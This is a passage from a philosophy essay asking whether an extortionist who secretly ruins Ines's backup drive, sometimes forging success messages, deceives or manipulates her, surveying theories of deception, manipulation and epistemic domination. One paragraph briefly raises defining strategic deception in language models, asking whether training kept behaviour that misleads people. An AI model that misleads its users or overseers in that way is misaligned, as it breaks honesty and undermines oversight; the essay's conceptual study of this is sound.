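Mahon's own definition requires that the deceiver bring about evidence, and that the other person form or keep the false belief on the basis of that evidence. The cases that led to this requirement concern Andrew, who wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he produces the belief by operating on Ben's brain, or by getting him to read a book about English vampires that somebody else wrote. He does deceive Ben if he writes the book himself in order to convince him.

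The forged message is the only thing the adversary does in the three versions that meets this requirement. In the reliance case, Ines's evidence is the test she ran herself, and he had no part in it, just as Andrew had no part in the other writer's book. Even the forgery deceives Ines only if it works as evidence for her. If she deletes the nightly messages unread and trusts the drive only because of the test, by this definition he has tried to deceive her and failed.

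The ruined drive in the cupboard comes close to being evidence too. If Ines opens the door in April, she will see it looking as it always did and take this as a sign that all is well. But the adversary only took care not to change how the drive looked. If he had replaced it with an empty casing, he would have created the evidence himself, and he would have deceived her as soon as she saw it and felt reassured.

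The absence of warning signs might itself count as evidence. People do infer from hearing nothing that nothing has happened, and sometimes they are right to. An adversary who ensures that there is nothing to hear could then be said to produce evidence of a kind. On this view, the reliance case would meet Mahon's definition only if Ines had relied on the silence, and she never thought about it. She also had a real warning sign in the missing messages, which the adversary did nothing to conceal.

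The requirement may be a little too strict. The brain operation shows that a deceiver has to work through the other person's judgment, and the adversary does this, since he counts on Ines to draw the usual conclusion from her test. Only the example of the book that somebody else wrote suggests that the deceiver must also produce the evidence, and it is less convincing. If Andrew knows that the book is nonsense and gives it to Ben for that reason, many people would say that he has deceived Ben. Still, unlike Andrew, who gave Ben the book, the adversary did not give Ines the March test.

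### Keeping her from finding out

Chisholm and Feehan's scheme is much broader. Suppose a man hides a section of the newspaper so that his wife won't learn of a harmless earthquake abroad. On their account, he has deceived her by preventing a true belief, even though he has given her no false one. They call this *negative* deception, while *positive* deception adds a false belief or maintains one. Negative deception also includes making a person lose a true belief, for example by distracting a forgetful man so that he permanently loses a memory.

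This wording is ambiguous in the same way as the traditional definition. On 10 March Ines has one fewer true belief than the day before because a belief she still holds has stopped being true, whereas the forgetful man has lost his belief.

The prevention of true beliefs fits the reliance case better, because the adversary damages the drive invisibly so that Ines won't learn that it is dead. In the by-product case, the thief doesn't mind whether Ines learns that the drive is gone, but he does prevent people from learning that he took it. If that counts as deception, he has deceived everyone in the office about himself, and so has every burglar who avoids being seen.

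Chisholm and Feehan also allow for deception *by omission*, in which a person lets a false belief arise or continue when he could have corrected it. Parents who leave a child believing in Santa Claus are an example. The adversary deceives Ines by omission in the reliance and cover-up cases, because he deliberately does not correct her for 83 days. The thief also does so if he realises somebody depends on the drive, and so does a colleague who opens the cupboard in April, sees that it is empty and decides not to mention it.

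Finally, they don't require intention, so the thief deceives Ines even if he never wondered what the drive was for. A shop that moves would also deceive every customer who hasn't heard about the move, which is hard to accept.

*The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) formalizes deception by commission and by omission in a logic of action and belief. It treats deception as reasoning about causes, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion drawn from earlier ones. For example, the forged messages seem to explain why Ines kept her belief, until we add that she wouldn't have noticed if they had stopped.

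The table applies the definitions to her belief that the drive works.

| What deceiving requires | By-product case | Reliance case | Cover-up case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally getting her to believe something false | No | No | No |
| Intentionally making her belief false | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intentionally getting her to believe something false or to persist in it | No | Only in comparison with open sabotage | Yes, if it is enough to lower her chance of finding out |
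| The same, by bringing about evidence | No | No | Yes, if she relies on the messages |
| Causing or sustaining a false belief, or removing or preventing a true one, intentionally | No, except about who took the drive | Yes | Yes |
| Any of these, or intentionally allowing them | Only if he knows that someone relies on the drive | Yes | Yes |
| Any of these, with or without intention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

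### Ignorance and error

Mahon doubts that negative deception is deception at all. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, but not mistaken like someone who thinks it is Riga. Preventing a true belief keeps a person ignorant in this way. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

Carson replies that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation that the person will provide it, or if he has promised or has a professional obligation to do so. Shlomo Cohen quotes both men in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023). Ines has no such understanding with a stranger who breaks into her office. But if the adversary works for a firm that she pays to look after her backups, she is entitled to take his silence to mean that nothing is wrong, so his silence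 deceives her even though he forges nothing.

Another reply applies to stale beliefs and doesn't depend on anyone's obligations. The objection assumes that the uninformed person has no view on the matter, like someone who has never thought about Estonia. But Ines believes that the drive works, so keeping her from learning about the damage means keeping her mistaken. Mahon therefore can't dismiss the reliance case as mere ignorance. If it isn't deception, that must be because the adversary supplied no evidence, or because her error would have lasted just as long without any further effort from him.

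Both reasons seem good to me, but not decisive. Like a deceiver, the adversary intends her to be wrong and benefits from it, but he does nothing to produce or support her belief. It is more accurate to say that he took advantage of her trust in the drive than that he deceived her.

### Convincing someone of a falsehood

Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, gives a different reason to doubt that causing a false belief is always deception. He distinguishes convincing someone of a falsehood from merely causing her to have a false belief, and thinks only the first is deception.

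Cohen gives examples of sellers who, in his view, manipulate their customers but don't deceive them, because they convey nothing untrue. In one, a drug company knows that people associate blue with calm, so it makes its tranquillisers blue. Customers come to think, falsely, that these pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones. Pills have to be some colour, and the colour blue is neither true nor false. In another, a seller makes a house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. The buyer can see the house exactly as it is, and can keep the pine scent too.

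Cohen argues that manipulation impairs a person's judgment, while deception gives false information to judgment that is working normally. He therefore requires a deceiver to communicate a falsehood, which must directly cause the false belief, meaning that the person takes it to justify the belief. The communication doesn't have to be spoken or written. Packing a suitcase in full view, for example, conveys "I am about to go on a journey" by a convention that everyone understands. Cohen counts rearranging a physical space among the ways to deceive without language, and he says that a seller who conceals a defect in a house deceives the buyer.

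On this account, the forged messages deceive Ines, provided she would give them as her reason for trusting the drive. The reliance case doesn't count as deception, because Ines doesn't look in the cupboard between 1 March and 1 June and so can't draw any conclusions from what is in it. By contrast, a seller who papers over a crack tells the buyer something false about the wall, because the buyer inspects the house and draws conclusions from what she sees.

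Cohen's alternative, manipulation that causes false beliefs without deceiving, doesn't fit the reliance case either. Blue pills and pine scent bias people's judgment, but Ines's judgment works as well in April as it did in March. The adversary changes what her old data were about, without impairing her reasoning or giving her wrong data. Cohen's argument does show that a person can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving, so the adversary's intention to keep Ines in error doesn't settle whether he deceives her. But neither of Cohen's two mechanisms covers the reliance case, since he built both for people who influence what their victims think.

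Other philosophers reject the argument. In *Deceiving versus manipulating* (2024), Don Fallis says that Cohen's definition leaves out clear cases of deception, and defends a definition based on evidence. He also objects to Cohen's view that deceiving is morally worse than manipulating. Cohen reasons that we have a strict duty not to convey falsehoods, but at most a weaker duty to make sure that others judge well. Fallis answers that manipulation of Cohen's sort is very common online, and he finds it hard to believe that much of what happens there is morally better than old-fashioned deception, as Cohen's view implies.

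Their moral dispute matters little in Ines's case. The adversary has wrecked her property and means to extort money from her, and neither is more forgivable if he didn't deceive her. The dispute could matter more when someone had a right to make the change, as when a company changes its own service, because the concealment may then be the only thing to complain about.

### Deception without intention

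In most cases, animals and plants mislead one another without intending to. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, proposes defining human deception in the same way as deception by animals and plants. On his account, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead someone. Its function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it has survived. For example, when the western hog-nosed snake plays dead, predators are fooled and leave, so snakes that play dead survive to do it again. Misleading predators is therefore not an accident, even if the snake doesn't intend it.

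Krstić distinguishes a behaviour's function, which is its most immediate effect, from the benefit that follows. The function of playing dead is to mislead predators, and the benefit is getting rid of them. In the reliance case, the immediate effect is a ruined drive, which misleads nobody. But the adversary also ruins it quietly, and an earlier functional account, by Artiga and Paternotte, counts behaviour as deceptive if its function is to prevent someone from acquiring new information. If extortionists keep damaging backups invisibly because victims who don't notice end up paying, their stealth has that function and is deceptive on this account.

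The account may again be too broad. Krstić says that a snake playing dead also deceives a harmless passer-by, although the snake gains nothing from doing so. A burglar's stealth survives because it keeps the police uninformed, but by the same reasoning it could also count as deceiving Ines in the by-product case.

A definition of deception that doesn't require intentions is appealing when the adversary may be a machine. Thormann (2026) notes in *Defining Strategic Deception* that researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, and the traditional definition requires both. With a functional definition, researchers could ask instead whether training preserved some behaviour because it misled people. They would still have to decide whether leaving people uninformed counts as misleading them.

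### Acting on the world and acting on a mind

Psychologists have tried to distinguish the ability to block someone's actions from the ability to change his beliefs. In 1992 Beate Sodian and Uta Frith had children protect a treat in a box from a puppet thief. In the sabotage task the children could lock the box, and in the deception task they could tell the thief that an unlocked box was locked. Children with autism had little trouble with the sabotage but were much worse at the deception, so being able to sabotage does not guarantee being able to deceive.

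*Out of sight or out of mind* found a similar split in a game in which a child hides a penny in one hand and another player guesses which. It confirmed earlier findings that children with autism were unusually poor at the game and that skill at it went with success on false-belief tests, and it analyzed the children's mistakes more closely. The children with autism enjoyed keeping the penny out of sight, but they didn't treat the game as one of keeping information from the other player. Typically developing children did, as did children with an intellectual disability whose mental age was the same as or lower than that of the children with autism.

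In the reliance case, the adversary hides the damage but lets the nightly messages stop, so anyone who paid attention to them could work out what had happened. In the cover-up case, he hides that evidence too.

These experiments support the view that deception is more than obstructing a rival. They are less informative about covert change, because a locked box stops the thief whatever he believes. Suppose instead the child moves the treat to a second box while the thief is out of the room. This is a physical act, like sabotage, but if the thief then goes to the wrong box, he does so because his belief is out of date. She may have wanted him to go there, or she may just have thought the second box was safer. An experimenter couldn't tell which from watching her move the treat, and a child who understood nothing about beliefs could move it just as well.

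Some birds protect their food by moving it after a rival has seen where it is. Western scrub-jays hide food and steal what other jays have hidden. *Social cognition by food-caching corvids* (Clayton, Dally and Emery, 2007) describes how jays that have stolen food themselves return to food that another bird saw them hide, once that bird has gone, and move it to a new hiding place.

Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton had shown this with 21 hand-raised jays in three groups of seven. In an earlier study, one group had watched other birds hide food and then stolen it, a second had stolen food without seeing it hidden, and a third had watched but never stolen. Each jay now had 15 minutes to hide wax worms in a tray of sand, either in view of another jay or with a towel blocking that bird's view. Three hours later, it got the tray back in private, along with an unfamiliar tray, and could eat the worms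 it found or hide them again.

The table shows the average share of recovered worms that the jays hid again.

| Jays' earlier experience | Another jay had watched | Hidden in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and stolen, tested in Davis, California | 44% | 6% |
| The same birds, tested again in Cambridge | 28% | 8% |
| The same birds, with one watched tray and one private tray | 45% | 4% |
| Stolen only | 44% | 9% |
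| Watched only | 10% | 6% |

Every difference between the watched and private conditions was statistically significant except the one for jays that had never stolen. When the experienced thieves hid worms again after being watched, they mostly chose new places. In the two-tray test, each bird filled one tray in front of another jay and the other in private, one straight after the other, and later got both back. The birds mostly moved worms from the watched tray, so they weren't just restless from having recently been watched.

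A jay that moves a worm makes its rival's information out of date without giving any sign of the change. Emery and Clayton suggested that this might be tactical deception. But the jay is equally safe if its rival finds out that the worm has gone, as long as the rival doesn't find out where. So this is a by-product case in the terms used for Ines, even though the jay acts because of what its rival saw. Moving the worm is like changing a stolen password. It isn't deception on Mahon's definition, since the jay produces no misleading evidence, but it can be on Chisholm and Feehan's, because the jay prevents its rival from learning where the worm is now.

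Whether the jay intends that is harder to establish. It could have learned to move any food it hid in front of another bird without having any idea what that bird knows. The birds in the third group had watched others hide food a great deal but hardly moved anything, which is evidence against both a rule that all jays are born with and one they learn just by watching. Emery and Clayton favor the explanation that a jay uses its own experience as a thief to anticipate theft by others. That would mean it plans around what a rival might do, but wouldn't show that it wants the rival to be wrong.

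## Whether it counts as manipulation, and of an epistemic kind

Most definitions of deception don't cover an adversary who quietly ruins the drive and lets Ines go on trusting it. "Manipulation" may describe what he does better, because people use the word for many ways of getting what one wants without falsehood, including rearranging the world around somebody.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow to show how much the word "manipulation" covers. A man called Smith has had a fight with his wife and asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who have talked him down and want him kept overnight, and the officer admits him.

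Smith got his way with the police by changing their state of mind, making them believe he was a suicide risk. Noggle calls this psychological manipulation. It didn't work on the admitting officer, who knew exactly what Smith was doing. Smith instead used situational manipulation, changing the circumstances until the officer had no real alternative to admitting him.

Situational manipulation can work in two ways. It can lead people to decide differently, as when legislators attach an amendment so unappealing that a bill's own supporters vote the bill down. It can also change the result while everyone decides as before, as when a party redraws electoral districts to win more seats from the same votes. William Riker, a political scientist who collected such tactics, described them as "structuring the world so you can win".

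### A decision that has to stay the same

The reliance case seems to fit neither pattern. Unlike the legislators with their amendment, the adversary doesn't want Ines to decide anything new between March and June. But he can't ignore her decisions either, because his plan would fail if she bought a second drive in April. He needs her to stick to her decision to leave her backups as they are.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a party that packs its opponents into a few districts also relies on people voting as they did last time. The real difference is that redrawing districts works even when voters know about it, since they can't easily undo it by voting differently. Ines could undo the sabotage in an afternoon if she knew about it.

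The adversary also wants Ines to make one new decision, to pay the ransom. Ruining the backup makes paying the sensible choice, much as the scene on the water tower made admitting Smith the sensible choice. This is the ordinary kind of situational manipulation, which changes a person's decisions, but the threat also makes it coercion, which philosophers usually contrast with manipulation.

Removing the ransom lets us consider the stale belief on its own. Suppose a rival ruins the drive, and later Ines's main disk, only to make her lose her files and miss a deadline. Like the extortionist, he needs her to keep trusting the drive, so this is still a reliance case. But he doesn't want her to do anything she wouldn't have done anyway. If he manipulates her, it can only be through her unchanged belief about the drive.

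Noggle suggests thinking of psychological manipulation as a trick and situational manipulation as a trap. A trick gets someone to choose one option while the others stay open, whereas a trap closes options. Traps work best when nobody recognises them, so people disguise them or trick their targets into entering. The ruined drive is a trap because it closes the option of restoring the files. The adversary didn't have to lure Ines into it, since she was already relying on the drive when he ruined it.

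### Applying the main theories

Robert Goodin defined manipulation in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) as power exercised deceptively and against another person's "putative will", meaning what that person would have decided without the interference. Whether the adversary acts deceptively depends on the definition of deception. Before June, Ines trusts the drive just as she would have without the interference, so nobody has deflected her from anything. On a looser reading, interference is against her will if she would have objected to it. But she would also have objected to an ordinary theft, so this reading doesn't distinguish manipulation from other wrongs.

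Other theorists define manipulation as hidden influence. Alan Ware, in 1981, gave four conditions for saying that one person manipulated another:

1. He changed what she values or chooses, or her reasons for choosing it.
2. He restricted or "structured" her alternatives to make her likelier to choose as he wished.
3. She didn't know or didn't understand how he was affecting her choices.
4. We would normally hold someone in his position responsible for the results.

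The rival fails the first condition, because Ines makes the same choices for the same reasons throughout. In the extortionist's case, suppose that on 1 June Ines thinks her drive wore out. She knows that the extortionist has locked her files, but not that he also took away her means of refusing him. Her payment then arguably meets all four conditions. It also fits Keith Dowding's summary of this view, which explicitly allows a physical reduction in someone's alternatives to count.

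Alan Strudler considers it sufficient for manipulation, though not necessary, that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. This describes the extortionist well. The ruined drive leads to the locked files and then to the payment only because Ines didn't know about the drive while she could still replace it. Again, it doesn't describe the rival, who doesn't change Ines's behaviour.

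Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum add that the target of a hidden influence could not easily become aware of it. In the reliance case, Ines could have realized something was wrong when the nightly messages stopped, but in the cover-up case she would have had to test the drive again. A common objection to all these accounts is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though everybody can see them. That is a good reason to deny that manipulation must be covert, but covert influence might still be enough for manipulation, which is all that matters here.

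Some theorists require only that the manipulator hide his intentions. Radim Bělohrad goes further and says that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. A stranger Ines has never met projects no intentions, so he would not satisfy this condition, but a firm that let her backups lapse and kept sending her monthly invoices for them would.

Another family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The adversary instead destroys one of Ines's options and leaves her way of reaching decisions as it was.

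The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Massimo Renzo's subtler version, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she falls short. From 10 March Ines has an excellent reason to buy a new drive and doesn't act on it, as the adversary intended. But this is a reason only in the sense that the facts favour buying one. Judged by the reasons available to her, she does nothing wrong. The encyclopedia's main criticism of theories like Renzo's is that they don't settle which sort of reason matters, and whether Ines counts as manipulated depends on the answer.

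That Ines reasons well doesn't by itself show that the adversary didn't manipulate her. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* retells an example by Moti Gorin. James stands to inherit a fortune from Jacques, who believes in God and thinks that life without God would not be worth living. James gives him seemingly sound arguments, which James himself accepts, that there is no God. Jacques follows them carefully and kills himself, as James had hoped. If James manipulated him, a manipulator can use his victim's sound reasoning. Unlike Ines's adversary, though, James changed his victim's beliefs.

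Trickery theories hold that a manipulator gets his target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear. Whether they cover the reliance case depends on their exact wording. In 1996 Noggle wrote that manipulation is the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of certain ideals, and a belief falls short if it is false. Taken literally, this covers the case, since the adversary sets out to make Ines's belief false and to keep her holding it. In 2020 Noggle wrote instead of getting someone to *adopt* a faulty mental state, but Ines adopted her belief in March, when nothing was wrong with it. Anne Barnhill's definition is narrower still, because it requires the manipulator to influence beliefs, desires or emotions *directly* (her emphasis).

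None of these philosophers seems to have had altered facts in mind, so it would be unwise to rest much on the 1996 wording. Noggle's latest theory, from 2025, that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, leaves the same uncertainty. The adversary made relying on the drive a mistake on 10 March, but turning a correct policy into a mistaken one is not quite the same as leading Ines into a mistake.

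Rudinow's own definition gives a different result. He defines manipulation as influencing people's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The persistence assumption is hardly a weakness, since nobody can manage without it. But ignoring automatic mail is a weakness, and an extortionist who picked Ines because he knew she wouldn't notice the missing messages would be playing on it.

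Medical ethicists have long counted changes to someone's circumstances as manipulation. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish manipulating a person's options from manipulating her information or her psychology. Someone who manipulates options changes what the person can do, for example by removing an alternative or attaching a reward to it. The extortionist manipulates Ines's options by making sure she can't restore her files and will have to consider paying. If he forges the messages, he also manipulates her information. The rival removes an option too, but not to steer her towards another, so he doesn't clearly belong in either group.

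The definition that suits the reliance case best comes from computer science. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, say that a manipulator deliberately makes an instrument of his victim while making sure to conceal this from her. They include "destructive" manipulation, which prevents the victim from doing something. Let *a* be the adversary, *i* be Ines, and *r* be the statement that her files are restored. Then, in its simplest form, the reliance case is

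Eᵈₐ(¬Eᵢr ∧ ¬KᵢEᵈₐ¬Eᵢr).

Eᵢr means that Ines's actions lead to *r*, Kᵢ means that Ines knows what follows, and Eᵈₐ means that the adversary deliberately brings about what follows. So the adversary deliberately keeps Ines from restoring her files and from knowing that he is deliberately preventing it. The formula doesn't mention any change in her beliefs. Leturc and Bonnet's example is an attack that cuts one computer off from the rest of its network without giving it any sign that it is under attack.

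Their operator for deliberate effects excludes side effects. If a man crashes a car to claim the insurance and somebody dies, he has deliberately brought about the crash but not the death. Similarly, the thief in the by-product case deliberately takes the drive but doesn't deliberately leave Ines without a backup, so the formula is false of him. The logic therefore separates the by-product case from the reliance case, as one would hope. But the definition is too broad, because it also covers a woman who secretly lets down a colleague's tyres to keep him from an interview, which most people would call sabotage rather than manipulation.

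### The arguments for and against

The argument that the adversary does *not* manipulate Ines has two premises.

1. To manipulate a person is to influence her mental states or her choices.
2. The adversary influences neither. Ines believes what she would have believed anyway, and chooses what she would have chosen anyway.
3. So he doesn't manipulate her. He commits sabotage, or theft if he takes the drive.

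The opposing argument needs more steps.

1. Preventing a change of mind that would otherwise have occurred is a way of influencing someone's mind.
2. The adversary prevents such a change, because Ines would have stopped trusting the drive if he had not kept the damage from her.
3. His plan works through her own agency, since it succeeds only if she goes on acting on her belief.
4. To influence someone's mind covertly, and so turn her own agency against her, is to manipulate her.
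5. So he manipulates her.

Redrawing districts changes nobody's mind or vote, so it looks like a counterexample to the first premise of the argument against. But it is more natural to say that the party manipulated the boundaries, or the election, than that it manipulated the voters. Similarly, the adversary manipulated the drive. Noggle himself takes seriously the possibility that situational manipulation is a kind of power grab rather than manipulation, and that people call it manipulation partly because those who do it usually disguise it.

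The second premise is true of the rival but not of the extortionist, who gets Ines to make a new choice when she pays. A defender of the argument can reply that he gets the money by an open threat, which is coercion rather than manipulation. That reply is fair, but it overlooks the version in which Ines never learns that he also killed her backup.

The first premise of the argument for manipulation is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. Tonya does what she had already decided to do, but Irving has still manipulated her, perhaps justifiably. So a manipulator can aim to keep a person's decision the same.

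Tonya was about to change her mind, but Ines was not. His quietness sustains Ines's belief only in comparison with open sabotage, so he prevents a change of mind that only his sabotage made necessary. The second premise is therefore doubtful in the reliance case. It would be clearly true if Ines had set a reminder to test the drive on 1 April and he had deleted it, because something he did besides the sabotage would then have kept her from finding out. But deleting the reminder would suppress a signal that would reveal the change, which makes this a cover-up case.

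The third premise is true, but it isn't clear that working through someone's agency brings the adversary much closer to manipulating her. Suppose a man saws most of the way through a rung of a ladder that a window cleaner climbs every morning. He needs the cleaner to keep believing the ladder is sound and to choose to climb it. People would say he had set a deadly trap, but hardly anyone would say he had manipulated the cleaner.

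Suppose he puts poison in a cook's sugar jar because he wants her to poison a guest. Her belief about the jar is stale in the same way, and she reaches for the jar as she does every day. It is natural to say that he used her, and much less strained to say that he manipulated her. Vance Kasten's 1980 definition helps to explain why. He held that manipulation involves a difference in kind between what a person means to do and what she actually does, when someone else has misled her into it. In this case, the cook means to sweeten the tea but poisons a guest.

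Leturc and Bonnet's logic also covers the cook. They define "soft" manipulation as manipulation in which the victim's actions lead to a result that she need not deliberately bring about. They also prove in their system the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, so the poisoner has poisoned the guest.

The cook's case shows that an unchanged decision can become a different act when somebody changes the world it depends on. This is the best reply to the claim that the adversary leaves Ines's choices as they were. But Ines is more like the window cleaner than the cook. She is the victim of the plan, which only requires her to leave her backups alone, not to do anything unusual or anything to a third person.

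For this reason the reliance case is better described as a trap than as manipulation, at least where there is no ransom. But the forged messages count as manipulation under nearly every theory that starts from trickery or hidden influence, because the adversary uses them to give Ines false reasons to keep trusting the drive. They may have made no difference to what she believed about the drive, but several of these theories, including Noggle's from 2020, define manipulation as an *attempt*, and the adversary certainly made one.

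### The objection from secret acts

A further objection to calling the reliance case manipulation is that every secret act makes some belief false. A car thief falsifies the owner's belief about where the car is, and a woman who quietly moves out falsifies her landlord's belief about who lives upstairs. If a hidden change and a false belief were enough for manipulation, everyone who did anything in secret would be manipulating somebody.

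Noggle makes a related point against theories that define manipulation by hidden intentions. Anyone who plans to do something objectionable, such as stealing a car, has a reason to hide it, but hiding the theft doesn't make it manipulative.

The usual reply is that most secret acts don't make use of the belief they falsify. The thief in the by-product case doesn't need Ines to go on being wrong, while the adversary in the reliance and cover-up cases does. The reply also fits most philosophers' view that manipulation must be intentional. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of a speaker who apologises for having manipulated someone without realising it. Baron thinks the apology sounds odd because people can't manipulate by accident. A few philosophers, including Kate Manne, think manipulation can be unwitting. But even an unwitting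 manipulator has to influence somebody, and the thief has no influence on anything Ines does before June.

The line between the cases is less sharp than this suggests. A car thief who has to reach the border before the owner calls the police also needs the owner to stay wrong, if only for two hours. Ines's extortionist needs much the same from her, so that she doesn't interfere. The cases still differ in how the victim's ignorance helps. The thief has the car as soon as he drives off, and the owner's ignorance helps him keep it. The extortionist gains nothing when he ruins the drive, and gets his money only because Ines failed to replace it. Some cases will fall between these two.

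A test that counts any use of a stale belief as manipulation wrongly includes surprise parties. The friends hiding in the kitchen need the guest of honour to go on believing that her flat is empty and to come home as usual. Some philosophers would accept that the friends manipulate her. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, and that people think it is because they have the worst examples in mind.

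Cohen also denies that the word has a strict definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, to call something manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. An act deserves the name more or less strongly depending on how many features it shares with the clearest examples, and to what degree:

- The manipulator intends to operate the person in this way.
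- He gets into her head.
- He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- He is not open about what he is doing.
- The effects on her are unwelcome.
- The influence is not what one would expect in the situation.

The adversary in the reliance case has several of these features. He counts on Ines to behave predictably, he hides what he is doing, she would hate the result, and nobody expects sabotage in an office cupboard. If he chose her because she ignores her mail, he also exploits a vulnerability. But he doesn't interfere with her thinking, and such interference is close to the centre of what most people mean by manipulation. In the cover-up case he interferes with her thinking too. The thief's act is secret, unwelcome and unexpected, but he doesn't intend to influence Ines at all.

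On this view the reliance case is borderline, and further argument may not settle it. Jongepier and Klenk suggest something similar about the concept of manipulation in general. Adapting a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, they note that geologists study mountains even though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes one.

### What would make the wrong epistemic

Barnhill advises people who disagree about whether to call something "manipulation" to find the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether that feature is objectionable. In all three versions the adversary harms Ines's property and wrecks her plan for keeping her files safe. An *epistemic* wrong would have to be a further wrong to her as someone trying to find out how things are.

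One way to look for it is to remove the other harms. Suppose the adversary changes his mind on 31 May. He never touches Ines's main disk, and he puts an identical drive in the cupboard with up-to-date copies of all her files. If she later learns the whole story in the by-product case, she can still complain that someone took her drive and brought it back. In the cover-up case, her complaint is more serious, because somebody sent her false reports about her own affairs for weeks, and she no longer knows which of her other automatic messages to believe.

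Her complaint is weaker in the reliance case. The adversary showed contempt by betting that she wouldn't check, but he left her means of checking intact. She could have tested the drive on any day in those months and got a correct answer. She did lose knowledge on 10 March, but an innocent change can have the same effect.

The philosopher Keith Harris's concept of epistemic domination helps to explain the difference. In *Epistemic Domination*, Harris uses the term for one party's ability to control the evidence available to another, who has no such control in return. Parents have this ability over young children because they choose the schools, the books and much of what the children hear. Epistemic domination comes in degrees, can be benign, and exists even when nobody exercises the control. When two people depend on each other for information, neither dominates the other, and each has some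 incentive to cooperate.

In the cover-up case, the adversary dominates Ines on the subject of her backups, because he decides what she hears about them and she has no influence over what he knows. In the reliance case, he controls a fact instead. He has even made the evidence less favourable to himself, because a test would now show that the drive is dead. Harris's methods of control are telling people things, limiting what others can tell them, and showing them true or fabricated evidence. They do not include changing the fact itself and leaving the evidence alone.

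Harris describes three harms that a malicious dominator can do, and Ines suffers them in an unusual way. The most obvious is false belief. The original paper describes people being made to *form* false beliefs, but *On Epistemic Domination*, Harris's December 2025 restatement on the Blog of the APA, also mentions causing them to *sustain* false beliefs. That wording fits a forger who sustains a belief that was true when Ines formed it.

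A dominator can also take away someone's justification by giving her misleading evidence against a true belief. Ines's adversary instead keeps genuine evidence from her, so her justification survives. This suggests that counting justified beliefs is a poor way to measure what he has done to her.

The last harm is disorientation, in which a person no longer knows whom to trust or what to believe. Harris notes that people can become disoriented just by realising that somebody else controls their evidence. For Ines it starts when she discovers the forgeries. Until then she was confident and wrong about one drive, but afterwards she may also doubt messages from the bank and the alarm company, although nobody has tampered with either.

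Domination is often easy to see. Citizens can tell when their government blocks websites, and according to the Blog of the APA, heavy-handed control makes people suspicious and leads them to look for other sources. Someone who changes the facts but keeps the familiar signals coming avoids this problem, because Ines encounters no restriction that would make her suspicious.

A company that both stores Ines's backups and reports on them has this power over her from the start. She would be better off if a colleague tested the drive now and then, since one party's control usually shrinks as another party gains some. The company wrongs her only if it abuses its position, but she has reason to want a second source even if it never does.

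Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) popularized the idea of wronging someone as a knower, but neither of its main examples resembles Ines's case. In one, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. In the other, a person can't make sense of her own experience because her society lacks the concepts for it, as when a woman was harassed at work before anyone spoke of sexual harassment. Ines has all the concepts she needs, and nobody has disbelieved her.

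Gaslighting comes closer. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), in which a husband hides things around the house and accuses his wife of having moved them. He too changes the world covertly, but he does it to convince his wife that her memory is failing, while Ines's adversary wants her to trust her memory of the March test completely. The adversary would become more like the husband if Ines grew uneasy in May and his forged messages persuaded her that she was imagining things. That would damage her confidence in her own judgment, and replacing the drive wouldn't repair that damage.

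These are all wrongs to Ines in particular. In *Environmental epistemology*, Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) argue that we can also judge surroundings by how well they allow people to form true beliefs. They call surroundings epistemically healthy or unhealthy depending on whether they meet certain norms. Critics who say that a social media site spreads misinformation too easily are criticising the site, not accusing any one user of being irrational. Someone might similarly criticise a house for having no bathroom without blaming the architect or the tenants.

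Some of these norms come from what a place or system is for. A school should be a good place to learn, and if it plays loud music during lessons, pupils may fail even though they and their teachers do nothing wrong. Similarly, the backup program is meant to let Ines know each night whether she has a new copy of her files. In the by-product and reliance cases it still does this, because it stops reporting success when the copying stops. The forger defeats this purpose, because Ines now gets the same message whether or not her files were copied.

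Other norms apply everywhere. Amico-Korby and colleagues propose that surroundings whose function is to deceive people massively are unhealthy, even if the people in them want to be there. Their extreme example is a brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with experiences of an ordinary life. Like the victim of the deceiving demon, this person reasons well but is wrong about nearly everything, and the fault lies with the surroundings. One ruined drive involves far less deception, though Amico-Korby and colleagues add that a much lower threshold might be defensible.

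Unhealthy surroundings don't imply that anyone has done wrong, because lightning or a flood can produce them. Amico-Korby and colleagues base the wrong on the ordinary duty not to harm others. People who can affect how easily others find things out have some obligation not to make it harder, although other considerations can outweigh that obligation.

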